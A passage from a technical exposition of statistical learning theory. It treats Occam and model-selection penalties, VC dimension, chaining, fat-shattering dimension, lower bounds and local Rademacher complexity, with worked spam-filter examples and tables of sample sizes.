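Nothing in the argument requires large classes. If every class contains a single rule, each rule has its own weight, and the bound depends on the weight alone. One way to assign weights is to write each rule as a string of bits, in a code where no rule's string is the beginning of another's. Let len(h) be the length of the string for h. A sequence of fair coin flips starts with that string with probability 2^(−len(h)), and it can start with the string of at most one rule, so these probabilities sum to at most one. They can therefore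 serve as weights, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (len(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle that simpler explanations should be preferred. A class of N_k rules with weight w_k corresponds to a two-part code, which first specifies the class and then the rule within it. Lugosi and Nobel (1999), in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*, trace penalties of this kind to work in the 1980s by Rissanen, Barron and others, who used the length of a binary string as the penalty, following a minimum description length principle.

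For example, Seldin counts 2^(2^d) binary decision trees of depth d, one for each way to label the 2^d leaves if the questions inside the tree are fixed. His weights give a tree of depth d a penalty of 2^d + d + 1 bits. Suppose that a tree of depth 3 errs on 6% of the training emails and one of depth 10 on 2%, at both sample sizes.

| Tree | Code length | Bound on true error, n = 10,000 | Bound on true error, n = 1,000,000 |
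|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 3, training error 6% | 12 bits | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| Depth 10, training error 2% | 1,035 bits | 21.0% | 3.9% |

With 10,000 emails the bound is lower for the short code, even though the longer one fits three times as well. The order reverses at about 172,000 emails.

The analyst must set the code before seeing the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips and 10,000 emails spread evenly over the 1,024 leaves of the deep tree. Taking the majority label in each leaf gives a training error of about 37%. If the analyst now calls this tree the most natural one and gives it a one-bit code, the formula gives a bound of 39%, but the true error is 50%. The original code gives a bound of 56%, which is valid but uninformative. The union bound fails for the new code because any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings could have received it, depending on the sample, so their possible weights add up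 to far more than one.

Weights that reflect real prior knowledge are legitimate. If the knowledge is wrong, the bound becomes looser but stays valid.

### What should the penalty measure?

For infinite classes, ln N_k is not available. Vapnik's classical penalties instead use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Massart notes that these penalties are conservative, and often impractical because the VC dimension is usually hard to compute.

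*Model Selection and Error Estimation* gives a general recipe for replacing it. The recipe works with any estimate that is below the true risk of ĥ_k by more than ε with probability at most c·exp(−2mε²), where c and m are constants. It adds √(ln k/m) to the estimate and chooses the class with the smallest total. The extra term makes the failure probabilities of the classes fall like 1/k², so their sum is finite. The average risk of the selected hypothesis is then close to the best trade-off between approximation error and the average penalty. A more accurate error estimate gives a better selection.

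The table compares four penalties for a class with 1,000 cells and 10,000 examples. The first is the finite-class penalty without its δ term, and the other three come from that paper. In one case the examples spread evenly over all the cells, and in the other they all fall in ten cells. The last column is the additional penalty for selecting the class with index 1,000.

| Penalty based on | All 1,000 cells occupied | Ten cells occupied | Extra cost of selection |
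|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.002 |
| VC dimension | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.037 |
| Number of labellings on the sample | 0.912 | 0.092 | 0.235 |
| Rademacher complexity on the sample | 0.246 | 0.025 | 0.079 |

Unlike the first two penalties, the two computed from the sample are affected by the 990 empty cells. But their guarantees have larger constants, because a random penalty can itself be wrong. Counting rules gives the lowest total when the examples fill all the cells, and the Rademacher penalty gives the lowest when they fill only ten. To compute the Rademacher penalty, the learner has to fit random labels in every class on the list. A later paper, *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties*, lowers the penalty further by taking the Rademacher average only over the rules in each class that fit the data well.

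All four penalties shrink like 1/√n. Massart traced this to the Hoeffding-type inequalities used to derive them, which allow for the largest variance that a bounded loss can have. But the difference in loss between a rule and the best predictor often varies less as the rule gets better. When the variance of this difference is at most proportional to the excess risk, as with the squared error for bounded outcomes, Bernstein-type inequalities give a penalty without the square root. For 1,000 cells and 10,000 examples, the order of the penalty falls from √(693/10,000) = 0.26 to 693/10,000 = 0.069, before constants.

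Lugosi and Nobel proved a bound without the square root, but a factor of ten multiplies its whole right-hand side, including the lowest risk in the class. If the best possible filter errs on 4% of email, the bound can never fall below 40%. For the squared error, they avoid this problem by subtracting the risk of the best predictor from both sides.

Lugosi and Nobel's main method measures the complexity of each class by the size of a small set of rules, built from the first half of the data. Every rule in the class has nearly the same losses as one of the rules in this set. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the set's size, plus 2 ln k for the choice of class. The method then selects a rule using the second half of the data. It works even for some classes with infinite VC dimension. For example, if class k contains all regions formed from at most k convex sets, the risk still converges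 to the best possible one when the inputs have a density. They concede that the method is not computationally feasible in general.

A penalty can also be too small. Massart reports a result by Castellan on choosing the number of pieces in a histogram. If the penalty is less than half the number of pieces divided by n, the criterion selects very large models even when the true density is flat. *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (Blanchard and Massart, 2006) proposes using this failure to set the constant. The learner tries penalties proportional to the number of parameters, finds the smallest multiple that does not lead to very large models, and doubles it. The doubling rule had theoretical support for Gaussian data, but its justification for classification was left open.

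### Choosing with held-out data

A learner with held-out data needs no penalty. It sets aside m examples, fits one candidate from each of the K classes on the other n − m, and keeps the candidate with the lowest error on the held-out examples. Devroye chose the number of neighbours this way. The finite-class bound applies with K in place of N and m in place of n. On average, the chosen candidate's true error exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln K/(2m)), however complex the classes are. For m = 2,000, this bound is 0.034 with 100 candidates and 0.048 with 10,000.

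The extra risk from choosing a class on held-out data is often smaller still. Blanchard and Massart apply Bernstein's inequality to the held-out comparison and find that this extra risk adapts to the amount of noise in the labels, even if the learner doesn't know that amount. If the labels contain no noise, one version of their bound limits the average risk to three times that of the best candidate plus 4.7(1 + ln K)/m. The second term is 0.013 for K = 100 candidates and m = 2,000. They call it "painstakingly difficult" to design penalties that adapt in this way.

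In the cells example, suppose the learner has 1,000 examples with noiseless labels that change at two points. Structural risk minimisation settles on about 16 cells, because its penalty allows for noise that isn't there, and the true risk is about 0.03. A learner who instead trains on 800 of the examples gets a risk of about 0.006 with 100 cells, and holding out the other 200 will usually be enough to show that this is better than 0.03.

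Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) proved in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* that there are two types of problem such that every method whose penalty does not depend on the training data has a large error on at least one, while selection with held-out data has a small error on both. The Rademacher penalty does depend on the training data, so the result does not rule it out. But *Model Selection and Error Estimation* also shows that a simple held-out estimate recovers Lugosi and Nobel's main guarantee, and may improve on it substantially.

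A held-out set is therefore the better default when examples are plentiful, independent and identically distributed. K must then be the total number of candidates the learner compares on the held-out set, including any trained later because the first results were disappointing.

Penalties are preferable in other situations. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011) point out that with very few examples, held-out estimates can be unreliable and use up data that training needs. Blanchard and Massart add that the held-out part may not represent the rest when observations are independent but not identically distributed, such as measurements at fixed, chosen inputs. They also note that the held-out choice is unstable in practice, which is why practitioners prefer cross-validation, where each part of the data is held out in turn. In principle, a penalty can use all n examples for training, but in 2006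 the constants in the theory were too large to show an advantage from this. Koltchinskii, whose lecture Blanchard and Massart were discussing, replied in his *Rejoinder* (2007) that he did not expect those constants to stay prohibitively large forever.

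## When does the number of hypotheses overstate the samples needed?

Suppose a spam filter flags an email when its share of capital letters is at least t, and the learner chooses t from N thresholds. For ε = δ = 0.05, the union bound requires about 9,820 emails if the computer stores t in 32 bits and about 15,670 if it stores t in 64 bits. The extra bits move the threshold by less than a millionth, which almost never changes the label of an email.

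If the n sampled emails are sorted by their share of capitals, the labels a threshold gives them depend only on where it falls in this order. Thresholds can therefore label the sample in at most n + 1 ways, whatever N is. With n + 1 in place of N, Massart's lemma gives Rad_S(F) ≤ √(ln(n+1)/(2n)), and the sample requirement stops growing at about 20,580 emails, even if the threshold t can be any real number.

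The figure n + 1 is itself a pessimistic count, because neighbouring thresholds disagree on a single email. For this class we can find the complexity directly. Let S_k be the sum of the first k random signs in the sorted order, with S₀ = 0, and let a rule output −1 on the first k emails and +1 on the rest. Its correlation with the signs is (S_n − 2S_k)/n. Since S_n has mean zero and the signs are symmetric, the average of the largest correlation is 2/n times the average maximum of S₀, …, S_n. The complexity of the 0–1 losses is half of that. The highest point of an n-step random walk averages at most √(2n/π), so

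Rad_n(F) ≤ √(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.80/√n.

Neither N nor a logarithm of n remains. The table gives the number of emails for ε = δ = 0.05.

| Available thresholds | Union bound over rules | Counting labellings | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,360 | 16,550 | 7,440 |
| 2³² | 9,820 | 20,580 | 7,440 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 15,670 | 20,580 | 7,440 |
| Every real number | no bound | 20,580 | 7,440 |

The union bound is still the tightest of the three for 1,000 thresholds, because its proof avoids the factor of 2 from symmetrisation. For the same reason, the bound from counting labellings is tighter only beyond about 6 × 10²⁷ thresholds.

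### The growth function and the VC dimension

The growth function of a class is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced the term in 1968. A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

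Thresholds have VC dimension d = 1. They shatter one point but not two, because no threshold flags the lower of two points without flagging the higher. Intervals on a line have d = 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rules that are constant on each of K cells have d = K. Half-spaces in k dimensions have d = k + 1 (Duchi and Seiler, 2019). Convex regions of the plane have infinite VC dimension, because a convex polygon can pick out any subset of points on a circle.

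The number of hypotheses N overstates the samples needed when the VC dimension d is far below log₂ N. Shattering d points takes 2^d different rules, so d ≤ log₂ N for every finite class. For the K cells, N = 2^K and d = K, so counting rules does not overstate the samples needed. For 64-bit thresholds, log₂ N is 64 but d is only 1.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns d into a limit on the growth function. For n ≥ d, the number of labellings is at most

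C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. The growth function is therefore either 2ⁿ for every n or at most a polynomial in n, with nothing in between. Thresholds and intervals attain the sum exactly.

*Haussler's proof of Sauer's lemma* (Hsu, 2020) outlines a short proof. The proof represents each labelling by the set of points it labels 1, then deletes a chosen point from every set in the family, except where the deletion would produce a set the family already contains. This keeps the number of sets the same. The deletion step is repeated with all the points until nothing changes, and the final family contains every subset of each of its members.

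A deletion step never enables the family to shatter a new set T. If the deleted point lies outside T, all intersections with T stay the same. If it lies inside T, any set that kept the point did so because the family already contained the same set without it, so the family had both versions before the step. The final family shatters each of its members, so the original family shattered them too, and each has at most d points. The sum above counts all sets of at most d points.

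Combining this with Massart's lemma gives

Rad_n(F) ≤ √( d ln(en/d) / (2n) ).

For a linear rule with nine features and an intercept, d is 10, and the VC bound requires about 117,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. The union bound requires about 57,400 if each of the ten weights has 32 bits and about 106,000 if each has 64, so counting rules at ordinary precision gives a smaller figure even in this case. The advantage of the VC bound is that it also covers real-valued weights.

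The lemma considers the worst set of n points, and real samples may be easier. Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, point out that Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed the number of labellings to be small only on average. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, uniform convergence holds precisely when the VC dimension d is finite.

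### Chaining: removing the logarithm of n

Massart's lemma uses only the number of loss patterns and the length of the longest one, as if all the patterns were far apart. Dudley's chaining method also uses the distances between them. The distance between two loss vectors is the root mean square of their differences, so two patterns of 0–1 losses that differ on a quarter of the examples are 1/2 apart. A cover at radius t is a finite set of vectors such that every loss vector lies within t of one of them, and N₂(t) is the size of the smallest such cover.

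Take covers at smaller and smaller radii and let f_j be an approximation to f from the j-th cover. Then

f = f₀ + (f₁ − f₀) + … + (f_k − f_{k−1}) + (f − f_k).

Massart's lemma applies to each bracket except the last, which is small by construction. On coarse scales the differences are long but there are few of them, while on fine scales there are many but they are short. Adding up the scales gives an integral, which Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, states with explicit constants:

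Rad_S(F) ≤ inf over α ≥ 0 of [ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N₂(t)) dt ],

with the integral running over radii t from α upwards.

Thresholds show how one scale contributes. Take n = 8,192 sorted emails. At scale j, divide them into 2^j equal blocks and move each threshold down to the nearest block boundary. From scale 4 to scale 5, the approximation either stays where it is or moves by one block of 256 emails. There are at most 17 different changes, and each is a vector of length at most √256 = 16. Massart's lemma limits the contribution of this scale to

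16 · √(2 ln 17) / 8,192 = 0.0046.

At scale 10, each block has eight emails, and the 513 possible changes contribute at most 0.0012. Each further scale divides the length by √2 but adds only about ln 2 to the logarithm, so the contributions shrink quickly. When n is a power of two, the contributions from all scales sum to less than 5/√n. This bound no longer contains the logarithm of n, but its constant is about six times that of the direct calculation.

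For a general class we need covers whose size does not depend on n. Haussler proved in 1995 that (C/r)^d patterns are enough to come within a share r of the examples of every pattern, for some constant C. Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy, whose paper gives a simpler proof, recall that Matoušek compared the argument in the original to "a magician's trick". For 0–1 losses a share r corresponds to the distance √r, so ln N₂(t) is at most d ln(C/t²). The square root of this has a finite integral down to t = 0, which makes the complexity at most a constant times √(d/n). The sample requirement is therefore of order

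( d + ln(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where the earlier argument had d ln(1/ε) in place of d. Alon and colleagues credit the removal of the logarithm to the combined work of Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand, and note that no bound in terms of d alone can improve this order for uniform convergence.

Removing the logarithm does not tighten the bound for most purposes, because the constant becomes much larger. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the cover bound ln N₂(t) ≤ d ln( (8e/t²) ln(7/t²) ). Substituting it into Kakade's formula gives about 17√(d/n). The bound with the logarithm, √(ln(en/d)/2) · √(d/n), is smaller unless n/d has at least about 250 digits.

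Bartlett and Mendelson prove a bound of order √(d/n) that can be tighter, because d is the VC dimension of the class on the sample itself. In the earlier example, where the sample occupies ten of the 1,000 cells, d is 10 instead of 1,000.

### Infinite classes with a logarithm of their own

A class can have infinitely many members and a huge VC dimension and still have a complexity that depends on the logarithm of a finite number. One example is the class of all weighted averages of N functions, which Bartlett and Mendelson observe has the same Rademacher complexity as the N functions themselves. For any fixed signs, the correlation of a weighted average with the signs is the weighted average of the N functions' correlations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

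Now let φ₁, …, φ_M be basis functions with values in [−1,1], and consider all sums Σ βⱼφⱼ with total weight Σ|βⱼ| at most B. Each such sum is B times a weighted average of the 2M functions ±φⱼ, so Massart's lemma gives

Rad_S ≤ B √( 2 ln(2M) / n ).

The bound grows slowly with the number of basis functions. Greenshtein (2006), in *Best subset selection, persistence in high-dimensional statistical learning and optimization*, describes a study of handwritten digits with 7,291 training examples of 256 pixels each. Including products of up to seven pixels gave about 10¹⁶ features. With B = 1 and features scaled to [−1,1], the bound is 0.041 for the 256 pixels and 0.101 for all 10¹⁶ features.

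A sampling argument shows why an infinite class can behave like a finite one. Suppose we draw κ basis functions at random, choosing φⱼ with probability proportional to |βⱼ|, multiply each by the sign of its βⱼ, and replace the original sum with B times their average. The root-mean-square change in the prediction, averaged over the random draws, is at most B/√κ. Every sum in the class is therefore close to one of at most (2M)^κ such averages, and the logarithm of their number is at most κ ln(2M). Greenshtein and Ritov (2004), in *Persistence in high-dimensional linear predictor selection and the virtue of overparametrization*, attribute this argument to Maurey.

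#### How fast may the total weight grow?

Greenshtein and Ritov study linear prediction with m = n^α features, where α > 1, so the features outnumber the n examples. They use squared loss, and their class H_n contains all coefficient vectors β whose entries' absolute values sum to at most b_n. They call a procedure persistent if its excess risk over the best member of H_n tends to zero in probability.

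Their proof bounds all the risks at once through a table of averages. Write X₀ for the outcome and set γ₀ = −1 and γⱼ = βⱼ. The prediction error is, up to sign, Σ γⱼXⱼ, so the true risk is

L(β) = Σ γⱼγₖ E[XⱼXₖ],

summed over all pairs j and k. The empirical risk has the same form, with sample averages in place of expectations. If Δ is the largest error among these averages, then

| L(β) − L̂(β) | ≤ ( Σ|γⱼ| )² Δ ≤ (b_n + 1)² Δ

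for every β in the class. There are at most (m+1)² averages. If the variables are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that Δ is of order √(ln m / n), and ln m is only α ln n. The gap therefore vanishes if b_n² √(ln n / n) tends to zero, or

b_n = o( (n/ln n)^(1/4) ),

which means that b_n grows more slowly than (n/ln n)^(1/4). Greenshtein and Ritov also prove this under moment conditions for unbounded variables. *Compressed Regression* adapts the argument to a learner who works with compressed data, and *Compressed Regression* (2007) repeats the same limit on b_n for the uncompressed case.

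Ignoring constants, the limit on b_n is 5.7 for 10,000 examples and 16.4 for a million. It grows as a fourth root because the slope of the squared error also increases with b_n. If the slope of the loss stays bounded, the contraction lemma gives a bound containing b_n√(ln m / n), and b_n may grow almost as fast as √(n/ln n), which is 33 for 10,000 examples and 269 for a million. Greenshtein proves this rate for bounded, uniformly continuous losses. Greenshtein and Ritov prove it for squared error when the data are normally distributed and the best predictor is sparse. They asked whether bounded variables alone would allow growth beyond the fourth root, and Greenshtein still had no answer in 2006.

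For predictors with at most k nonzero coefficients, ordinary counting again gives the right limit on k. There are fewer than m^k ways to choose the features, and the logarithm of m^k is αk ln n, so k can grow with n as long as it grows more slowly than n/ln n. Greenshtein and Ritov prove that no procedure can be persistent once k reaches a constant multiple of n/ln n. They conclude that there is "asymptotically no harm" in offering the learner many more features than examples, and recommend the inverse of Occam's razor for prediction. This advice assumes a limit on the total weight or on the number of features used.

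#### Limits on length

Limiting the length of the weight vector instead removes even the logarithm. As shown earlier, linear scores with weight vectors of length at most B, on inputs of length at most R, have complexity at most BR/√n, for any number of weights. But R can grow with the number of features. If an input has m features that are each about 1 in size, its length is about √m, and the bound becomes B√(m/n).

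Greenshtein gives an example where the kind of limit placed on the coefficients matters. The features are independent standard normal variables, unrelated to the outcome, so the best coefficient vector is zero. The learner minimises the squared error on the training data over vectors of length at most s, where s is smaller than the standard deviation of the outcome. When the number of features m is much larger than the sample size n, the learner can nearly always lower the training error by using the full length s, so the excess risk stays near s², however large n is. With a limit on total weight that grows slowly enough, the excess risk tends to zero. A limit on length works well if the inputs are short, for example when a few features are large and the rest are tiny.

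The basis functions can also form an infinite family. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, consider sums of units that each apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of p inputs. For a target that such sums can represent with total weight v, they prove a bound on the mean squared error of order (v⁴ ln p / n)^(1/3), which can be small even if p is much larger than n. This improves on a more familiar bound of order v√(p ln(n/p)/n) when p exceeds roughly the cube root of n.

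### Real-valued functions and the fat-shattering dimension

The VC dimension applies to functions with two values. For real-valued functions, the fat-shattering dimension requires a gap of width γ between high and low values. A class F fat-shatters points x₁, …, x_m at scale γ if there are fixed levels r₁, …, r_m such that, for each of the 2^m ways to mark the points high or low, some f in F has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at the high points and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at the low ones. The dimension fat_γ(F) is the largest such m.

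For non-decreasing functions from the line to [0,1], marking one point high and the next one low requires the second level to be at least γ above the first. The levels must also fit into [0,1] with a margin of γ/2 at each end, so fat_γ is 1/γ, rounded down. For example, the class fat-shatters ten points at γ = 0.1. The dimension is finite at every scale but grows without limit as γ shrinks.

The fat-shattering dimension of linear scores with the length limits above has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of weights. If these scores fat-shatter m points, each point has a fixed level such that, for any signs σᵢ, some f is at least γ/2 above the level where σᵢ = +1 and at least γ/2 below it where σᵢ = −1. The levels are fixed, so their contribution averages to zero over random signs, and the Rademacher complexity on these points is at least γ/2. It is also at most BR/√m, so m ≤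 4B²R²/γ².

The rate of convergence depends on how fast the fat-shattering dimension fat_γ rises as the scale γ shrinks. If fat_γ grows like γ^(−p), Bartlett and Mendelson bound the complexity by order 1/√n for p below 2 and order n^(−1/p) for p above 2. Non-decreasing functions have p = 1, so the 1/√n bound applies to them.

A learner may know the dimension at only one scale γ. No sample size can then guarantee an error below γ in general. Consider all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ. Their fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is 0, yet one of them is almost 0 on every sampled point and almost γ everywhere else. The natural target is an error of γ + ε from a number of examples of order

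( fat_γ(F) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε²,

as for binary classes with d in place of fat_γ. In October 2026 Alon and colleagues proved that this is achievable for every class of functions with values in [−1,1] and for every distribution. They also constructed, for each γ and each dimension, a class that needs this many examples.

Earlier bounds did not combine an error of γ + ε with a sample size free of extra logarithmic factors. According to Alon and colleagues, the classical bounds from the 1990s had an error of Cγ + ε, with a constant C above 1, and extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice removed the logarithms but kept C. Aiyer and colleagues reduced the error to γ + ε but kept logarithms. The constant matters because more data cannot reduce the term Cγ. For functions with values between 0 and 0.05, a bound with C = 4 and γ = 0.05 allows an error of 0.2, although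 no two values differ by more than 0.05.

The loss of a constant comes from chaining at a scale where the covers stop improving. A class with finite fat_γ has covers at radii just above γ/2, so α = γ/2 in Dudley's formula. The term 4α is then 2γ, and symmetrisation doubles it to 4γ. The culprit is the distance between successive approximations. Two approximations that each lie within α of the same function can be 2α apart, so the differences do not become short as the radii approach α. Alon and colleagues choose the covers jointly, at the price of larger covers, so that the differences do shrink. Their version of chaining has α in place of 4α:

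Rad_S(F) ≤ α + (32/√n) ∫ √(ln N₂(α + t²)) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

They also construct covers at radius γ/2 + τ whose log-size is at most a constant times fat_γ · ln³(e/τ), independent of n. The integral is then finite and of order √(fat_γ), so the complexity is at most γ/2 plus a term of order √(fat_γ/n). Symmetrisation doubles this bound, so its first term becomes γ.

### Comparing the measures at 10,000 examples

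The table compares upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity of the losses at n = 10,000. The bound on the generalisation gap includes twice this complexity. The column for ln N uses √(ln N/(2n)), and the column for d uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma with Massart's lemma. Any class of losses in [0,1] has complexity at most 0.5, so a bound above 0.5 is uninformative. The norm-based bounds for linear rules and weighted votes are for the ramp loss, which gives higher training errors than the 0–1 loss used with the first two columns. BR for the linear rules and the total weight for the votes are each five times the margin.

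| Class | From ln N | From d | From a norm or direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 64 bits | 0.047 (ln N = 44) | 0.023 (d = 1) | 0.008 |
| Constant labels on 1,000 cells, ten examples in each | 0.186 (ln N = 693) | 0.406 (d = 1,000) | 0.123 |
| Linear rules on ten of a million features, 32-bit weights | 0.131 (ln N = 345) | 0.101 (d = 10 for each choice of features) | no norm limit |
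| Linear rules with 1,000 weights of 32 bits | above 0.5 (ln N = 22,181) | 0.406 (d = 1,000) | 0.050 |
| Linear rules with a million weights of 32 bits | above 0.5 (ln N = 22 million) | above 0.5 (d = 1,000,000) | 0.050 |
| Weighted votes of a million simple rules, 32-bit weights | above 0.5 (ln N = 22 million) | above 0.5 (d up to 1,000,000) | 0.269 |

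## Can fewer samples suffice, with this method or another?

The measures in the last table all give upper bounds on the number of examples ERM needs. These bounds may be loose, and another learner may need fewer examples. In the worst case, however, the requirement can fall by only a constant factor, because every learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for a class that labels d points in every possible way. Larger reductions require an assumption that excludes the worst case, such as low label noise or a loss for which averaging several predictors works better than choosing one.

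### Learning as guessing the bias of coins

Suppose that x falls into one of d equally likely cells and that the class contains all N = 2^d ways to label the cells. Before sampling starts, a fair coin flip for each cell sets the probability of label 1 there to either (1+β)/2 or (1−β)/2. The best rule gives each cell its more likely label, and each cell the learner gets wrong adds β/d to the excess risk. The learner therefore has to work out separately for each cell which label is more likely.

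Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, use this construction for an optimisation problem. Their calculation shows that after m flips, any guess about the direction of the bias is wrong with probability at least (1 − β√(2m))/2. Each cell receives n/d labels on average, so the learner gets at least a share (1 − β√(2n/d))/2 of the cells wrong on average. A large bias is easy to detect and a tiny bias costs little, so the hardest bias lies in between and shrinks as n grows. With β = √(d/(8n)) the share is at least 1/4, and the average excess risk is at least

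β/4 = √(d/(128n)) ≈ 0.088 √(d/n).

For every learner, some setting of the biases makes the average excess risk at least this large. The average excess risk of ERM is at most √(ln N/(2n)), which is 0.589 √(d/n) for this class. So no learner can improve on ERM's worst-case average excess risk by more than a factor of 6.7.

The lower bound is below the true sample requirement. In the earlier example with about ten noisy labels per cell, ERM had an excess risk of 0.053. A learner who knew that 1 was the likelier label everywhere could have avoided it. But if a coin flip decides the likelier label of each cell, no learner can do better than a majority vote in each cell. For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples are therefore too few for every learner, while 160,400 are enough by the union bound.

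The term ln(1/δ) comes from the problem of guessing which way a single coin is biased. Suppose there is one cell, the class contains "always 0" and "always 1", and β is just over 0.05. A majority vote is again the best strategy. It needs about 1,080 examples to keep the probability of picking the wrong rule at or below δ = 0.05, and about 3,820 for δ = 0.001.

The class of all labellings of d points has ln N = d ln 2, so no sample bound that depends only on N can have a smaller order than ln N/ε². Lecué proves this for every N in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, building the N rules from all the labellings of about log₂ N points. For the 0–1 loss, √(ln N/n) is the best possible order for any method, and ERM attains it. Particular classes, such as thresholds, can still need fewer samples.

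#### If the labels contain no randomness

The difficulty can remain without the coins, when every email has one fixed correct label but no rule in the class labels every email correctly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Its difficulty depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of points on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, the learner can still need on the order of d/ε² samples, because the distribution can spread over so many points that none appears twice in the sample, and fixed labels then look like coin flips to the learner.

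If K is finite, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen and use ERM to help with the rest. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on δ, Ben-David and colleagues show that K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, and that some classes need this many. For d = 10, K = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, this is about 100,000 examples, compared with 10 million for d/ε².

### When 1/ε replaces 1/ε²

The number of examples falls sharply if some rule in the class never errs. The lowest empirical risk is then 0, so ERM returns a rule with no errors on the sample. A rule whose true risk exceeds ε labels n independent examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the union bound, the probability that any such rule survives the sample is at most

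N(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ N e^(−εn).

This is at most δ once n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. For a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, about 340 examples are enough, compared with 7,450 before. Here a single error eliminates a bad rule, whereas with noisy labels the learner has to compare the fluctuating error counts of different rules.

Intermediate cases depend on the variance of loss differences. On each example, subtract the loss of h\* from the loss of h. The mean of this difference is the excess risk of h, and its average on the sample is at most zero for ĥ. Bernstein's inequality, which sharpens Hoeffding's when the variance is small, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

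L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ √( 2v ln(N/δ)/n ) + 2 ln(N/δ)/(3n),

where v is the variance of the loss difference for ĥ. Now assume, as for the penalties without a square root, that for every rule in the class this variance is at most c times the excess risk. The excess risk then appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ (2c + 4/3) ln(N/δ)/n.

In classification, the variance condition holds if the class contains the best possible predictor and every email's more likely label has probability at least (1+q)/2. If h disagrees with h\* on a share s of all email, the variance is at most s and the excess risk is at least qs, so the condition holds with c = 1/q. The table gives the number of examples needed for a million rules and δ = 0.05.

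| Probability that a label differs from the likelier one | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 3,360 |
| At most 10% | 1,290 | 12,900 |
| At most 40% | 3,810 | 38,100 |
| At most 49% | 34,100 | 341,000 |
| No assumption (union bound) | 7,450 | 745,000 |

When labels are close to coin flips, the condition helps only when ε is small. In *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, Massart and Nédélec (2006) show where it starts to help for classes of VC dimension d. If q is below √(d/n), the condition doesn't change the order of the worst-case risk, which stays at √(d/n). Above that threshold, the average excess risk of ERM is at most of order d/(nq), times a logarithmic factor. The hardest coins in the coin argument also had a bias of order √(d/n), and a larger q excludes them.

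Whether the logarithmic factor, 1 + ln(nq²/d), is needed depends on more than the VC dimension. Massart and Nédélec show that it disappears for some classes, but that no learner can avoid it for half-spaces.

If we instead assume that the best rule has a small true risk L(h\*), the excess risk is of order √(L(h\*) d/n) + d/n, up to logarithms. When every label is wrong with probability 25%, L(h\*) is 0.25 and this bound shrinks only like 1/√n. The bound of Massart and Nédélec shrinks like 1/n in that case, apart from the logarithm, because q is 0.5.

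### Local Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity of the whole class gives no rate faster than 1/√n. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) uses the variance condition to measure the complexity of only the low-error rules that ERM is likely to pick.

Let ψ(r) be c times the Rademacher complexity of the loss differences whose variance is at most r, or an upper bound on this quantity. If we know that ĥ has a small excess risk, its loss difference has a small variance, so only rules with a small variance matter. Their complexity is lower, which gives a better bound on the excess risk, and the argument can start again from there. It stops improving at the fixed point r\*, where

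ψ(r\*) = r\*.

Bartlett and colleagues require that ψ(r) does not decrease with r and that ψ(r)/√r does not increase. The ratio ψ(r)/r then falls from infinity towards zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of r, called r\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times r\*/c, plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/n.

For a finite class, loss differences with variance r form vectors of length about √(rn) on the sample, and Massart's lemma gives ψ(r) = c√(2r ln N/n). The fixed point is

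r\* = 2c² ln N / n,

so the excess risk is of order c ln N/n, as Bernstein's inequality gave directly. Take a million rules, n = 10,000 and c = 1. Starting from r = 1, repeated application of ψ gives 0.053, 0.012, 0.0058, 0.0040 and 0.0033, and the sequence approaches 0.0028. The value 0.053 is what the complexity of the whole class provides.

The theorem's constants are its weak point. It multiplies r\*/c by 705, which makes the bound larger than 1 in this example, while Bernstein's inequality gives 0.0056 at δ = 0.05. Bartlett and colleagues do not think 705 is optimal.

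The method is more useful for infinite classes. For binary classes, r\* is of order d ln(n/d)/n. For linear predictors with a limit on the length of the weight vector, r\* depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the matrix of inner products between the examples, divided by n. If every example has length at most 1, then up to a constant

r\* ≤ min over k of [ k/n + √( (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/n ) ].

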